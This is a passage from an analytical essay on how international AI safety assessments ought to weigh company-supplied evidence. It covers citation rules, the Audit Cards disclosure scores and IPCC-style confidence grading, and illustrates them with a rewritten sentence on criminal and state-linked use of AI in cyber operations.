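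The rule is also easy to satisfy without meeting its purpose. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI supports its warning about open models and sophisticated malware by citing the 2026 safety report and reference 384, which is Anthropic's account of the automated intrusion, in which the attacker used Anthropic's own closed models. The warning would pass because the safety report isn't a vendor source, even though the report's malware case came from Google and neither company's case involved an open model. Checking who produced the data would reveal this problem, unlike counting the types of citation.

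"Capability claim" should include a company's statement that its model can't do something dangerous, because companies can also have a reason to report low scores. The rule would then stop an assessment from repeating "below our threshold" on a developer's word, which is probably the rule's most valuable use.

A workable rule would separate the panel's findings from companies' claims. The panel could report a capability as a finding only if there was evidence for it from someone who doesn't share the company's interest. It could list claims without such evidence separately, with the company's name, the date, and what outsiders would need to check them. It could update this list in the briefs it issues between annual reports. Readers would then have current information without the panel appearing to endorse it.

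No citation rule can produce corroboration that doesn't exist. For restricted models, whether there will be a second source to cite depends on whether outsiders get access. Ottenheimer makes a related point about steam boilers and unsafe ships. Parliaments regulated them before anyone fully understood the physics, and did so by demanding access for inspectors and punishing false claims.

### Recording how a test was done

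Even with two sources, readers need to know how independent each one was. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard record to accompany any evaluation of an AI system, which can be a separate document or a section of a system card. Stephen Casper, one of the paper's four authors, also belongs to the safety report's writing group.

An audit card covers six subjects:

- who the evaluators are, including their expertise and background
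- what they tested, for what purpose, and when the result will be out of date
- how they ran the test and why a given score means what they say it means
- what access, time, computing power and money they had
- how someone chose them, who paid them and what incentives they had
- who reviewed the work, and how to report a mistake.

For each of these, the evaluators also give their justifications, assumptions and limitations.

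METR's November 2026 assessment of research at Anthropic shows why an audit card is useful. A reference list would name METR as the author, and a coder would correctly classify the source as non-industry. An audit card would add the terms of the work, such as METR's access to internal data, its free use of Anthropic's models and Anthropic's redactions. METR published these facts itself, but audit cards would put them in the same place for every test.

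Staufer and colleagues examined 20 reports on leading models from 2023 to early 2025 and found that most evaluators published much less. They scored each subject 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for the selection and payment of evaluators. Thirteen of the 20 reports had nothing on access and resources, and 17 had nothing on selection and payment.

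Outside evaluators were no better at disclosing how evaluators were selected and paid. The only three reports with any information on this came from Cohere and Google. Every report by METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI institute scored zero, though who chose and paid the evaluator matters most when the evaluator is an outsider. METR has since become much more open about its terms. The scores measure only disclosure, so an evaluator that reported having no review process, and justified that, would get full marks for review.

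Audit cards have the same weakness as the documents they accompany, because the people who ran the test fill them in. A company could describe generous access and leave out the conditions attached to it. The cards also don't suit claims that involve no test, such as the number of people who use ChatGPT. Their main advantage for an assessment is that they make omissions obvious. If the writers required a card for every test behind a major finding, they could respond to an empty line on payment by asking the evaluator about it or lowering their own confidence in the finding.

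### Stating confidence

The IPCC's guidance for authors, revised in 2010, has a method for that last step. Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also rate the agreement between sources as low, medium or high. They then use both ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. They use a separate scale for probability, on which "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%.

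Bengio and colleagues use some of the same words without this structure. In a table on cyber threats, they write that AI is "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing and "likely" to have contributed to influence operations, without giving probabilities for either term. They base the phishing judgment partly on "several sources" that report attackers using AI, and all three sources quoted for this have asterisks. Several reports should raise confidence only if they contain separate observations, and should raise it less if their publishers all benefit from the same conclusion.

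Readers can also misunderstand a carefully defined scale. In a 2009 experiment with sentences from IPCC reports, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that people took "very likely" to mean a much lower probability than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers beside the words helped. A low grade doesn't show why confidence is low, so the label on a finding that depends on one company should include the company's name as well as the grade.

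The executive summary of the 2026 safety report has a sentence that would benefit from both. In it, Bengio and colleagues write that criminals and attackers associated with states "are actively using general-purpose AI in their operations". With the sources described in the main text, it could read:

> AI companies report that criminals and state-linked groups have used their systems in cyber operations. A security firm found that a ransomware group had used a destructive script probably written by an AI model, which partly supports the finding on criminals (high confidence). The evidence on state-linked groups comes only from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (medium confidence).

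The grades differ because the claim about criminals has some support from outside the AI companies, in CrowdStrike's analysis of the script. The claim about state-linked groups rests on three companies' separate observations. These are better evidence than one company's claim, but outsiders can't check how the companies linked the accounts to states. A stricter reader might reasonably grade the claim about state-linked groups "low".

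The new version is about four times as long as the original, and an executive summary doesn't have room to expand every sentence that much. A shorter version, adding about a dozen words to the original, would be "AI companies report that criminals and state-linked groups use their systems in cyberattacks; outside evidence partly supports this for criminals, but is weak for states." If a government agency's own investigations later confirmed the use by state-linked groups, the writers could remove the last clause and cite the agency.
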